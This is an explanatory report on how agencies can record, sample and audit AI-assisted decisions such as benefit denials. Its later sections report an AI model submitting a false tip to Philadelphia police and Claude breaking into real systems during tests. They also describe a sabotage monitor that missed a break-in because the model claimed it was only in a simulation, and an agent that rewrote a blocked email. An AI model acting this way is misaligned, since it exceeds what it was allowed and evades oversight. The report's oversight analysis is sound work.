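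### Delay, reluctance or a reasonable choice

Some people would say there is no deep cause and decision records have simply had less time to develop. Financial control also developed slowly. Congress passed the first parts of the Antideficiency Act in 1870 and extended them in 1905. Agencies generally kept working through funding gaps until 1980, when an attorney general's opinion led to the modern government shutdown. GAO began publishing its yearly compilation of violations only with fiscal 2005, 135 years after the first statute. AI inventories date from 2020, so by that standard they are at an early stage.

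The recent record doesn't show steady progress. In 2025 OMB dropped the two questions that came closest to covering decisions, and in 2026 the European Union postponed its logging rules. Canada, however, strengthened its directive. Agencies were denying benefit claims for generations before they used AI, so the software being new doesn't fully excuse them for not knowing how many denials are wrong.

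A more cynical view is that agencies prefer not to know. Counting wrong denials creates work and bad headlines, and may oblige them to pay compensation. The Dutch tax authority did not change course for two years after its own legal adviser recommended compensating parents. But agencies that don't want to count usually behave like those that lack the resources to. The Department of Veterans Affairs is a partial exception because it filled in its missing safeguard entries, though these describe its procedures and do not include an error rate.

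There is also a reasonable argument that Congress is right to concentrate on money. It can't manage each claim, and its strongest sanction is to cut an agency's funds. If agencies fear that sanction, they will try to please the committees without being told. A Cato Institute article on the Federal Trade Commission makes a related point about hearings. The more effective a threat is, the less often Congress has to carry it out, so hearings would be infrequent and superficial whether Congress controlled an agency firmly or neglected it. The article therefore looks at how the agency behaved instead of counting hearings.

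The argument works best for problems a committee can recognise. Legislators can cut funding for a tool that costs too much. But wrong denials don't show up in a budget line, so an agency has little reason to fear a cut for errors the committee will never see.

Better evidence could separate these views:

| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision records are merely late | Agencies start to publish error counts as their AI programmes mature, without a scandal or a new law | Reporting forms ask less about decisions as the years pass |
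| Agencies prefer not to know | Agencies leave overrides and appeals uncounted even where their software already logs them | Agencies publish unflattering error rates by choice |
| Control of money is enough | Tools with high error rates lose funding | Funding bears no relation to error rates |

Nobody can check the last row, on whether Congress defunds the tools that make the most mistakes, until somebody has counted the mistakes.

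The most informative comparison would probably be between two errors in a single benefit programme, paying someone who is not entitled to money and refusing someone who is. Staff would detect either one by re-examining the claim, so difficulty in counting or seeing the errors cannot explain why an agency would look for one and not the other. If agencies search much harder for overpayments, the likelier reason is that overpayments cost the government money while wrong refusals cost only the claimant.

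The existing figures suggest this but don't establish it. Overpayments made up about $153 billion of the $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal 2025, or 82%, according to FOX 10 Phoenix. Agencies may make most of their mistakes in the claimant's favour, but a reviewer who samples an agency's payments will never see a claim that it refused outright. A few US benefit programmes re-examine samples of refused claims, and their results would be a good place to start.

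## What would a record of an AI-driven decision contain?

A useful record of an AI-assisted decision would include what the software produced, how much of that the official saw, what the official did, and whether the result was right. Most of this information already passes through an agency's computers, even if no one keeps it. A record of a single case can't show whether the official would have decided differently without the AI. An agency can estimate that only by comparing groups of cases.

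### When has AI driven a decision?

In everyday terms, AI drives a decision if the decision would have come out differently without it. Software can have that effect without ever proposing a result. In the invented benefits agency, it could take part in at least five ways:

| What the AI does | Example | What an examiner could override |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | It stops a payment and sends the letter | Nothing, until someone appeals |
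| Recommends | It displays "deny" beside the claim | The recommendation |
| Ranks or flags | It moves the claim to the top of the examiner's list | The flag, but not the choice of which claims to look at |
| Summarises the file | The examiner reads one page instead of sixty | Nothing, because a summary proposes no result |
| Drafts the reasons | It writes the denial letter | The wording |

The table runs from most to least automated, but AI's influence on the decision may not follow that order. Examiners who distrust the tool may ignore its recommendations, while a summary that omits a doctor's letter can lead a careful examiner to deny a valid claim. Even an AI-drafted letter can affect the decision if the examiner asks for it before deciding and finds it easier to sign than to rewrite.

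The National Archives lists five common uses of AI in federal agencies: answering research questions, summarising documents, writing first drafts, summarising meetings and revising documents. None of these involves recommending a result, so an override rate would not cover any of them. A single claim may also pass through several tools, so its record has to list each use of AI separately.

### Why the override rate does not measure influence

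In the invented agency, examiners deny 38,000 of the 40,000 flagged claims, so the override rate is 5%. Suppose the agency also has examiners judge a random selection of flagged claims without telling them about the flags, and they deny only 40%. Without the flags, examiners would have denied about 16,000 of the 40,000 claims, so the flags caused a net increase of about 22,000 denials. The figure is net because a flag might occasionally lead an examiner to approve a claim they would otherwise have denied, for instance if they distrust the tool.

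The override rate would be 5% whatever the blinded examiners did:

| Share of flagged claims denied without the flag | Denials without flags | Denials with flags | Net denials caused by flags | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 38,000 | 38,000 | 0 | 5% |
| 40% | 16,000 | 38,000 | 22,000 | 5% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 38,000 | 34,000 | 5% |

A denial that the tool caused may be correct. In the example, 3,800 of the 38,000 denials were mistakes. If examiners working without flags would have made no wrong denials, the tool caused 18,200 correct denials and 3,800 wrong ones. Some agencies would keep such a tool and others would drop it, but all would need both numbers to decide.

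*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared a judge's decisions with and without software recommendations in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge had to either release arrested people on a signature or require cash bail. Risk-scoring software recommended one or the other in every case, but the judge saw the recommendation only in a random selection of cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of those where the judge did not. An overseer who knew only the first figure might have thought that the judge was largely following the software. Showing the recommendations raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points and did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

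### How to run the comparison

The benefits agency could do much the same. Its tool would score every claim, but the claims system would store a random selection of the flags without showing them to examiners. Examiners would receive these claims mixed with unflagged ones, because they would soon guess if every unmarked claim were suspicious. Claimants should not know which group they are in either. As Ben-Michael and colleagues explain, showing a flag can then affect what happens only through the official's decision. Hiding 400 flags would be enough to estimate the 40% to within about five percentage points.

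The agency has to decide which effect of a flag to measure, because a flag both gets a claim a closer look and suggests to the examiner what they will find. If examiners review claims with hidden flags as thoroughly as those with visible flags, the comparison measures only the effect of the suggestion. To include the effect of the closer look, the agency would have to handle some of the claims with hidden flags like ordinary claims.

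Another method is to ask examiners for their view first, show them the AI's advice, and count how often they change their minds. This gives a result for each case, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) cautions that nobody can infer reliance when the person's first view already matched the advice. The method also takes up time that the tool should save, and examiners may be less willing to change an answer they have already given.

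*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a control group to estimate how often people accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. It divides the change in decisions by the share that went against the advice when people hadn't seen it. In the benefits example, 60% of decisions went against the flag when examiners hadn't seen it. Showing the flag cut that share by 55 percentage points, so examiners accepted flags they would otherwise have rejected about 92% of the time. In Dane County cases where the software recommended cash bail, the judge required it 43% of the time without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it, which gives a rate of about 15%.

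A fair objection to hiding flags is that the agency will pay some people it shouldn't. In the example, if the agency hid 400 flags, it would pay about 180 more ineligible claimants, though it would also spare 38 people a wrong denial. The agency could re-examine all 400 claims afterwards, because a benefits agency can usually check the file. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced a harder problem, because if a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done after release without it.

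### Nine fields and what they are for

The exact fields should depend on the system and its purpose, as Cobbe and colleagues point out. For a benefits tool, nine would cover most of what an auditor needs:

| Field | Invented entry | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier and time | Claim 204117, 3 March, 10:42 | Whether every claim has a record |
| Model and version | Risk model 4.2, with its settings | Whether errors rose after a change |
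| Inputs | Income records, two changes of address | Whether the data were accurate and lawful to use |
| Output | Score of 87, flagged | How many claims the tool flagged |
| What the examiner saw, and for how long | The score, for nine seconds | Whether the examiner could have reviewed the claim |
| Action | Denied | How often examiners overrode the tool |
| Reasons | Undeclared income in January | Whether the reasons fit the file and the rules |
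| Outcome | Payment stopped, later found to be wrong | How many denials were mistakes |
| Appeal | Claimant won in June | Whether the agency then corrected similar cases |

The EU's logging rules leave most of these fields to the supplier, and the proposed HALO Act would require only some of them for military targeting.

The record needs more than a list of the input data. *Decision Provenance* (2018), by Singh, Cobbe and Norval, proposes tracing how data flow through connected systems before a decision and what happens as a result. If a successful appeal showed that the income record came from another agency and was wrong, an auditor could use the trace to find every other claim that relied on it.

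Recording how long an examiner spends on a claim is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short. An examiner can't read a file in nine seconds, but one who takes twenty minutes may have reviewed it carefully or taken a break. The record should also show whether the examiner opened the file or only the page with the score.

Officials should write down their reasons when they make a decision. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave at the time, and Brandes notes that the Supreme Court restated this rule in 2020. One of Brandes's automatic checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after its decision. Brandes also proposes that the record state what the decision does not establish. For example, a denial over missing paperwork is not a finding of fraud, a distinction Dutch officials failed to make in the childcare benefits scandal.

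A form with the right fields can still produce records that don't explain the decision. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed in an EU database to explain why they restricted users' content or accounts. In 18 of them, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking its work.

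Brandes also put a single defect into each of 164 copies of three invented records. A standard format check caught the 51 copies missing a whole required section, and none of the others. More thorough checks can catch empty fields and contradictions, but no check of the record alone can catch a false entry that is correctly formatted and consistent with the rest of the record.

Officials may have reasons to falsify records, or at least to tidy them up. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. According to Brandes, some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records or even falsifying them. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation considered the change positive.

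One protection is to have different systems write different fields of the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes an unaltered log from a complete one. Digital signatures can show that nobody has altered a log, but showing that it is complete requires a second record that the audited system does not write. The benefits agency could compare its tool's log with the payment system's list of stopped payments. A stopped payment without a matching decision record would reveal a gap in the log. Zhao accepts, however, that no record can establish what the person who approved an action understood.

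### Outputs that vary and models that change

A traditional risk-scoring tool usually gives the same claim the same score each time. A language model often picks its words partly at random, so two summaries of one file can differ, and one may omit the doctor's letter. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to replay software that makes random choices. The software computes all its random choices from a single starting number, called a seed, which the agency records. Anyone with the same software, inputs and seed can reproduce the result.

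Reproducing a summary from a recorded seed works only if the seed accounts for everything that varies between runs. An agency that uses a vendor's model over the internet may not control the seed or the computers, so it should store the summary rather than rely on reproducing it. The stored text also shows what the examiner read.

A version number can be misleading too, because vendors may continue to patch or retrain the model behind it after a customer starts using it, as Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. The customer can also change the model's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting the settings that control how varied its answers are. Ojewale and colleagues want the audit trail to include these changes and who approved them. They describe a hypothetical health system where an assistant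 drafts doctors' visit notes, and some patients with abnormal test results then get late follow-up care. Investigators would need to know which version and instructions were active at each visit, and how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits.

The agency could write its contract to require notice of every update, and check whether it is getting that notice. Each week it could run the same 1,000 old claims through the tool and compare the results with the stored ones. If the tool uses a fixed scoring formula, a single changed score would reveal an update. If it uses a language model, the agency would need to run each claim several times to tell an update from ordinary variation.

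### Agents and their many small choices

AI agents carry out a task in many steps and choose each step themselves, which makes it harder to define a decision. An agent handling a benefit claim might look up tax records, choose between two conflicting dates, retry a failed search and draft a denial. If the agency records only the denial, it will miss the choice of date that caused it. Counting every step as a decision would produce a very large total that is a poor measure of how many people the agent affected. The most workable unit is probably one record for each effect on a claimant, linked to a log of the steps that led to it.

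*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging the steps relevant to the rules, such as database queries, messages and approvals, rather than every internal state of the model. An auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. A log can be useless if, for example, it shows that the agent queried a database but omits the question and the answer.

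Records of AI-driven decisions can easily lose context. In one example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log containing only the final email would look like routine work. They report that current tools seldom record retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

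They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log doesn't store, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events are logged. For example, if the benefits agency requires an examiner to open the file before approving a denial, a log that doesn't record file openings can't show whether the examiner did so. In their tests, checking each action before the agent took it and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per action, so 20 steps would add only about a sixth of a second.

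Zhao applies similar ideas to a firm's claim that "a person approves every external email". In the invented case, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm an email to a press address. But the separate server that issues the firm's approvals has no approval covering that email, so the claim is false. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, and Zhao classes the result as undecidable. An auditor could use the same method to test a benefits agency's claim that an examiner approves every denial letter, and should report the undecidable letters separately instead of counting them as approved.

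*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log other information, including an agent's reasoning and the plans it rejected. Rejected plans could show that the agent considered asking for a missing document and decided against it. But the reasoning is text that the model wrote, and it may not match the process that produced the answer. An auditor should treat it as a clue and check it against the agent's actions.

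### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete log would contain much of a claimant's private information. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the log may hold the full task, the agent's reasoning and the personal data it retrieved, which makes it an attractive target for hackers. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting only short summaries and hashes in the main trail and keeping the full documents in a store with stricter access. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does, so an auditor with permission can check the documents against the hashes.

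The same approach helps protect trade secrets. A vendor could give the agency a signed reference to its internal records, along with the model's version number, without handing over the records.

Kroll and colleagues go further with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The agency publishes one short code for its decision rule, another for the claimant's data and a third for the result. Nobody can work out the contents from the codes, and the agency can't later substitute different contents. It can also publish a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. The public can check the proof without seeing the rule, the data or the result, and a court can order the agency to disclose all three.

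This would be strong evidence that an agency had not invented its reasons afterwards or treated one person by a different rule. The approach has limits, some of which Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. The methods can be inefficient for some applications, and an agency could destroy the key that opens an envelope, though the court would know that the agency had misbehaved. The proof shows only that the agency applied its rule consistently. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have passed, because it averaged everyone's income in the same unsound way. An examiner's judgement is not a calculation, so the agency could seal the examiner's decision but couldn't prove that it followed from the file.

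### What the National Archives memo would preserve

US agencies may not have to keep all nine fields. Under the National Archives' August 2026 memo, using AI does not in itself create a federal record, but circulating AI material or relying on it to make decisions can. The question affects many people, since the government's discounted AI deals had more than 3.4 million users in May (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*).

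The memo also reminds agencies that they may destroy two kinds of record early: transitory records, which they need for less than 180 days, and intermediary records, which they use to make a later record. Its summary is looser than the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), under which neither kind may include anything the agency needs to "initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". The agency must also keep an intermediary record for as long as the business need lasts, even after the later record exists. An employee who read only the memo might delete a claim's score once the denial letter was ready, even though the schedule gives good reason to keep it.

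The Energy Department instead tells staff to destroy electronic intermediary records when they are 180 days old, in its *GRS FAQ 5.2* (2023, updated August 2026). A fixed period is simpler to follow, but an appeal can easily last longer.

Applied to the nine fields, the National Archives' rules would probably work out like this:

| Field | Would it survive? |
|---|---|
| Case identifier, action, outcome and appeal | Yes, in the case file, for as long as the agency's own schedule requires |
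| Inputs | The claimant's documents, yes. A temporary copy made for the tool may go early |
| Output | Yes, if the agency saves it and relies on it. It may never become a record if it stays on a vendor's platform |
| Model and version | Purchase and system documents, yes. The version used on a given day, only if the agency logs it |
| What the examiner saw, and for how long | Only if the agency captures the audit trail and uses it for official business |
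| Reasons | The final letter, yes. An AI draft may go early unless it contains significant changes or notes |

Drafts can be important evidence. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) excludes from early destruction any earlier version with comments that show how officials decided, if the final record lacks those comments. An agency would therefore have to keep an AI draft on which an examiner had handwritten "check income again." If the examiner accepted the draft unchanged, the agency could delete it, and the file would no longer show that AI had written the reasons for the decision.

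The rule on audit trails causes the biggest problem. In the National Archives' example, an agency keeps a trail of everything its staff do with AI, then captures part of it to investigate an employee, and that part becomes a record. This is sensible for misconduct, where somebody already has a suspicion, but much less suitable for counting mistakes, which requires keeping the trails of ordinary cases that nobody suspected.

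Agencies are free to keep more. The Federal Records Act requires them to make and preserve adequate documentation of their decisions, and the score that prompted a denial arguably belongs in it. The U.S. National Archives gives the example of an agency that makes staff save the AI prompts they use to search for documents in each freedom-of-information case, because it may later have to defend the search. A benefits agency could likewise save the scores behind its denials. The National Archives of Australia gives more direct guidance in *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies*, telling agencies to document the technology and processes behind AI content wherever possible, particularly when they rely directly on the output to inform a decision.

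## Can millions of decisions be accounted for?

Institutions can account for millions of decisions if the errors they are looking for are fairly common. US mortgage lenders already report every application and its outcome, and the US food-assistance programme estimates its error rate each year from about 50,000 cases. Rare mistakes are far harder to count, and a badly designed review can produce a reassuring but unreliable figure.

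### One row for every mortgage application

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 makes most US mortgage lenders keep a register with one row for each application. A row includes the loan's purpose and amount, the applicant's income, race, ethnicity and sex, the lender's decision, and usually the reason for a refusal. The lender uploads the register to a platform run by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), reviews any entries the platform flags, and certifies the result.

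The scheme is still running. The CFPB opened the platform for 2025 data on 1 January 2026, and lenders had until 2 March to file, according to Orrick's *CFPB launches 2025 HMDA database platform* (2026). Lenders with at least 60,000 applications and loans a year must also file every quarter.

The 2025 US mortgage data come from 4,782 institutions, according to the FFIEC, a council of US bank regulators. American Banker's *Rocket leads UWM in 2025 HMDA loan count, trails in volume* reports that one lender, Rocket, made 429,332 loans, or 6.33% of the market. That implies about 6.8 million loans in all, not counting refused and abandoned applications. People once had to ask each lender for a copy of its register, but anyone can now download it, according to CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available*. Some states also keep their own count. The South Carolina Department of Consumer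 Affairs logged 200,286 applications in 2025, with the action taken and the reason for each denial.

Many mortgage lenders run applications through automated underwriting software, such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, which returns a result like "Approve/Eligible". Since 2018, federal rules have required larger lenders to report which system they used and what result it gave. Regulators can compare the software's result with the lender's decision for each reported application, across most of the market. The public can't make this comparison because the CFPB withholds the software's result from the published data on privacy grounds.

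Even without that field, researchers can use the data to answer questions that a count of loans could not. The NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, wanted to know why home-purchase lending has been flat since 2023. It found that the number of people applying had stopped growing. Lenders had not become stricter, since they were approving about the same share of applications as before.

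The mortgage register doesn't record mistakes. A reviewer can say whether a benefits agency denied a claim wrongly, because the agency applies rules that somebody else wrote. A lender mostly sets its own standards, so a refusal that looks harsh may follow them. Regulators use the data mainly to look for discrimination, by checking whether lenders refuse similar applicants of different races at different rates. The mortgage scheme shows that thousands of institutions can report millions of decisions in one format, but finding out how many were wrong requires reviewing the cases again.

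### Food assistance re-examines a sample

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays for food assistance, known as SNAP, and the states decide who gets it and how much. Each month every state rechecks a sample of household files to work out what each household should have received. Together the states review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA re-reviews about half of those, according to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*. If a state finds an error, it must repay the household or recover the excess.

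USDA (2026) announced in June that SNAP's payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, above the 6% threshold set by Congress. The rate is a share of the money, not of the households, and it includes both underpayments and overpayments, which totaled $10.1 billion. More than 20 million households receive SNAP, and reviewers produced the national figure from a tiny fraction of the cases.

The figure is less reliable for a single state. If the states divided the 50,000 cases evenly, each would review about 940. A state with a true error rate of exactly 6% could then easily report anything from 4.5% to 7.5% by chance. The real calculation weights errors by their dollar value, which usually makes the figure even less certain. APHSA (2026), the association of state welfare agencies, calls the rates "complex, sensitive measures" that can fluctuate significantly. It represents the agencies with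 high error rates, but the arithmetic supports it on this point.

The luck matters because a 2025 law will generally make states with error rates of 6% or more pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs, starting in fiscal 2028. For a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year, 5% is $100 million. That gives states a strong reason to make fewer errors, but also to find fewer of them. USDA published no national rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016 because it had found most states' data unreliable.

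SNAP is also one of the few US programmes that re-examine refusals, which the payment error rate leaves out. USDA requires states to sample denied and terminated cases separately, and publishes another error rate that combines wrong refusals with faulty notices and other procedural errors. States can owe money for a high payment error rate, but not for a high rate of wrong refusals.

### What a sample would cost the benefits agency

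The invented benefits agency denied 38,000 flagged claims in a year, 3,800 of them wrongly, and doesn't know it. To find out, it could draw denials at random and have experienced examiners decide each one again from the file. The number of files it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the error rate the agency expects and e is the margin it will accept. The 1.96 means about 95 samples in 100 would give an estimate within that margin of the true rate. For an expected error rate of 10% and a margin of 1.5 percentage points, the agency needs to sample about 1,540 files.

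| Margin | Files to re-examine | Hours, at two hours a file |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 384 | About 770 |
| 1.5 points | 1,537 | About 3,100 |
| 0.75 points | 6,147 | About 12,300 |
| None | 38,000 | 76,000 |

The 3,100 hours are a year's work for about two people, and 76,000 hours would be a year's work for about 45. If an hour of an examiner's time costs $60, the sample costs about $185,000, or 3% of the $6 million that the agency paid for the tool.

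The total number of decisions hardly affects how many files the agency needs to check. If it had denied 38 million claims instead of 38,000, it would still need about 1,540 files. The volume of automated decisions is therefore a weak excuse for not knowing the error rate, though people often give it as the reason nobody can check them.

With this sample, the agency would expect to find about 154 wrong denials. It could then report that between 8.5% and 11.5% of its denials were wrong, affecting roughly 3,200 to 4,400 people. That range is precise enough to rule out a total of only 380.

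The agency would need to review many more files to make comparisons. If it has ten regional offices and wants the same precision for each, it needs ten times as many. Comparing age groups, or checking whether errors rose after the vendor updated the model, also takes more files. The agency would also need a separate sample of the 760,000 claims that the tool did not flag. If 2% of those were ineligible, a sample of 1,540 would put the rate somewhere between 1.3% and 2.7%, or about 10,000 to 20,000 claims, which is a wide range for anyone deciding whether to keep the tool.

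Reviewers make mistakes too. If 10% of denials are wrong, and reviewers miss a fifth of those and wrongly object to 5% of the correct ones, they will report an error rate of 12.5%. A second review of some of the files, like the one USDA does, shows how often two reviewers disagree.

If the agency corrected only the 154 cases in its sample, some 3,650 other people would still be without money they were owed. To help them, it has to work out why the errors happened, for example because the tool treats two changes of address as suspicious, and then search its decision records for every other denial with the same cause.

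### Rare harms

If the reviewers check 1,540 denials and find no mistakes, the agency still can't claim that it made none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of drawing n clean files in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 1,540 clean files, the agency can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.2%, which still allows up to 74 wrong denials in 38,000.

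To rule out a harm that occurs in one case in 100,000, the agency would need to check 300,000 cases and find no harm in any of them. At two hours each, the checks would take 600,000 hours, and the agency would need nearly eight years to make that many denials.

Random checks have a serious limit when a single mistake can be a catastrophe. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces hit about a thousand targets, one of them the school in Minab. If reviewers had checked 100 of those targets at random beforehand, they would have had a one in ten chance of picking the school. They would have done better to start with the targets whose intelligence was oldest. Checking the riskiest cases first can find a dangerous one, but it doesn't give an error rate, because those cases aren't a random sample. An institution that wants to do both needs both kinds of check.

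### A review that changed nothing

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits, had a programme similar to the one the invented agency needs. Staff lawyers reviewed a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions sent back on appeal.

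The lawyers reviewed drafts chosen at random, so the programme worked as an experiment. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, by Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, compares reviewed decisions with the rest, using the Board's internal data on nearly 600,000 cases. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won.

The Board was meanwhile advertising an accuracy rate of 94%, according to Medical Xpress (2019), while its output rose to 85,000 cases a year. David Ames, who co-wrote the study, said the reviewers had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". Ho and colleagues think the design was to blame. The Board's own lawyers supplied the accuracy rate, which was also a target for the Board, so every error they recorded made the Board look worse. Ho and Marcus, who also co-wrote the study, add in *When the VA misrepresents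 performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave Congress "no meaningful performance measure to evaluate".

The Board still reviews a random sample of drafts each month and tracks what happens to its decisions in court, but GAO found that the Board had not fully assessed the causes of its common errors. Other agencies probably have the same problem. *Due process and mass adjudication*, which draws on interviews with senior officials at three federal agencies, describes years of "fits and starts" as the agencies tried to balance speed against quality, without being clear what their reviews were for.

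The problem was who decided what counted as an error, not the use of sampling. The Board's sample was random and very large, and researchers could use it to show that the review was failing. A benefits agency could reduce this risk by having people outside the office that made the denials re-examine them, and by comparing the error rate they find with the results of appeals. If reviewers find almost no errors and judges keep finding many, someone should investigate why.

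### A person for every decision

Many agencies promise that a person will check every decision before it takes effect, which sounds stronger than checking a sample. If examiners at the invented agency spent two hours on each of the 40,000 flagged files, the work would take 80,000 hours a year, or about 47 full-time examiners. At nine seconds per file, it would take 100 hours. In either case, the agency could truthfully say that a human reviews every flag.

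Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for human oversight. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed tool. He would require agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they use the tool, and to submit that evidence to public review. In the Dane County bail experiment, the software's recommendations did not make the judge significantly more accurate, which gives Green's view some support.

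*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at USDA, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" at a conference in October 2026. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. He wanted the tools to do the work and "then report back to us". Rojas was talking about AI agents on computer networks, not about benefit claims, and he would let agents work alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

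Rojas has a point about the staff needed to check every action, but an agency could check a sample instead, as his own department does when it oversees the re-examination of 50,000 food-assistance cases a year. Finding the time for a sample may also be easier than he suggests. A State Department official at the conference estimated that the department's chatbot saves its users about two hours a week. If that is right, the time such a chatbot saves about 31 employees would be enough to staff the benefits agency's sample.

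Checking a sample of decisions can't replace human review of each one when a mistake is irreversible, because sampling finds errors only after the harm is done. A wrongly denied claim, by contrast, can be paid later, though possibly after the claimant's rent is due.

### Logs that nobody read in time

On 18 July 2026 an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages was the police's site for unsolved murders, where Claude filled in the form. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

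Both sides had a record. Anthropic could reconstruct what the model had done, and once the police knew to look, they found the tip in the website's files, marked as spam. It had never reached a detective. The tip did no harm only because of the spam label, and nobody seems to have been checking those labels either. A genuine tip marked as spam could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of misbehaviour the company had found, and describes the real-world impact of all four as minimal. Anthropic had been searching its logs for months by then. In July it looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did in each run,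 and found three cases. The search missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those in August while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic had Claude read those. The wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing as bad or worse. People could not have read that many transcripts, since even at one minute each it would have taken more than 150,000 hours.

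An institution that uses AI to read its logs has to find out how much the AI misses. By the same sampling arithmetic, if people checked 3,000 of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over and found nothing wrong, as many as 470,000 of the rest could still be bad. Finding the four known break-ins again is encouraging, but a scan that catches only half of such cases would catch all four about one time in sixteen. The AI reading the logs can also be fooled. Anthropic tested monitors that look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the worst of the break-ins, because the model had argued that it was only in a simulation and the monitor accepted this claim.

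A benefits agency has an easier job because its records have fixed fields. Simple software can list every denial that took under a minute, or every appeal that succeeded, but someone still has to read the list. A search also finds only what its designers anticipated, so one built to catch break-ins may well miss a false tip.

### The auditors promised under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor to assess the controls, and have an independent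 board committee oversee all of it. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by that January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything.

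These audits are unlikely to reach individual decisions such as a benefits agency's. The White House wants controls that stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and the accord also covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers. A model can be safe in all those respects and still help an examiner wrongly deny 3,800 claims. Developers signed the accord, but the agency where the mistakes happen did not, and its tool may not even use a model from one of the six signatories.

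The audits could cover individual actions by the models themselves. A false tip to the police is arguably a model using a system in an unexpected way, and an auditor testing Anthropic's monitoring could ask how long it took to notice that tip. But an auditor can also assess controls by reading the written procedures and confirming that a monitoring team exists, much as the US inventory records whether a monitoring process exists. The published terms don't specify which kind of audit the companies have to buy. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic is more specific. It gives METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the break-ins, and lets employees share confidential information.

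Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do them. Her question is still fair, because accountants who audit listed companies work to detailed standards and answer to a regulator, and no equivalent yet exists for the people who will audit AI models.

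In October the administration's AI task force also told the companies to report rogue behaviour by their models, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Because these reports cover single incidents, they are closer to a decision record than an audit of controls is. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and in the Philadelphia case the police heard nothing for 81 days.
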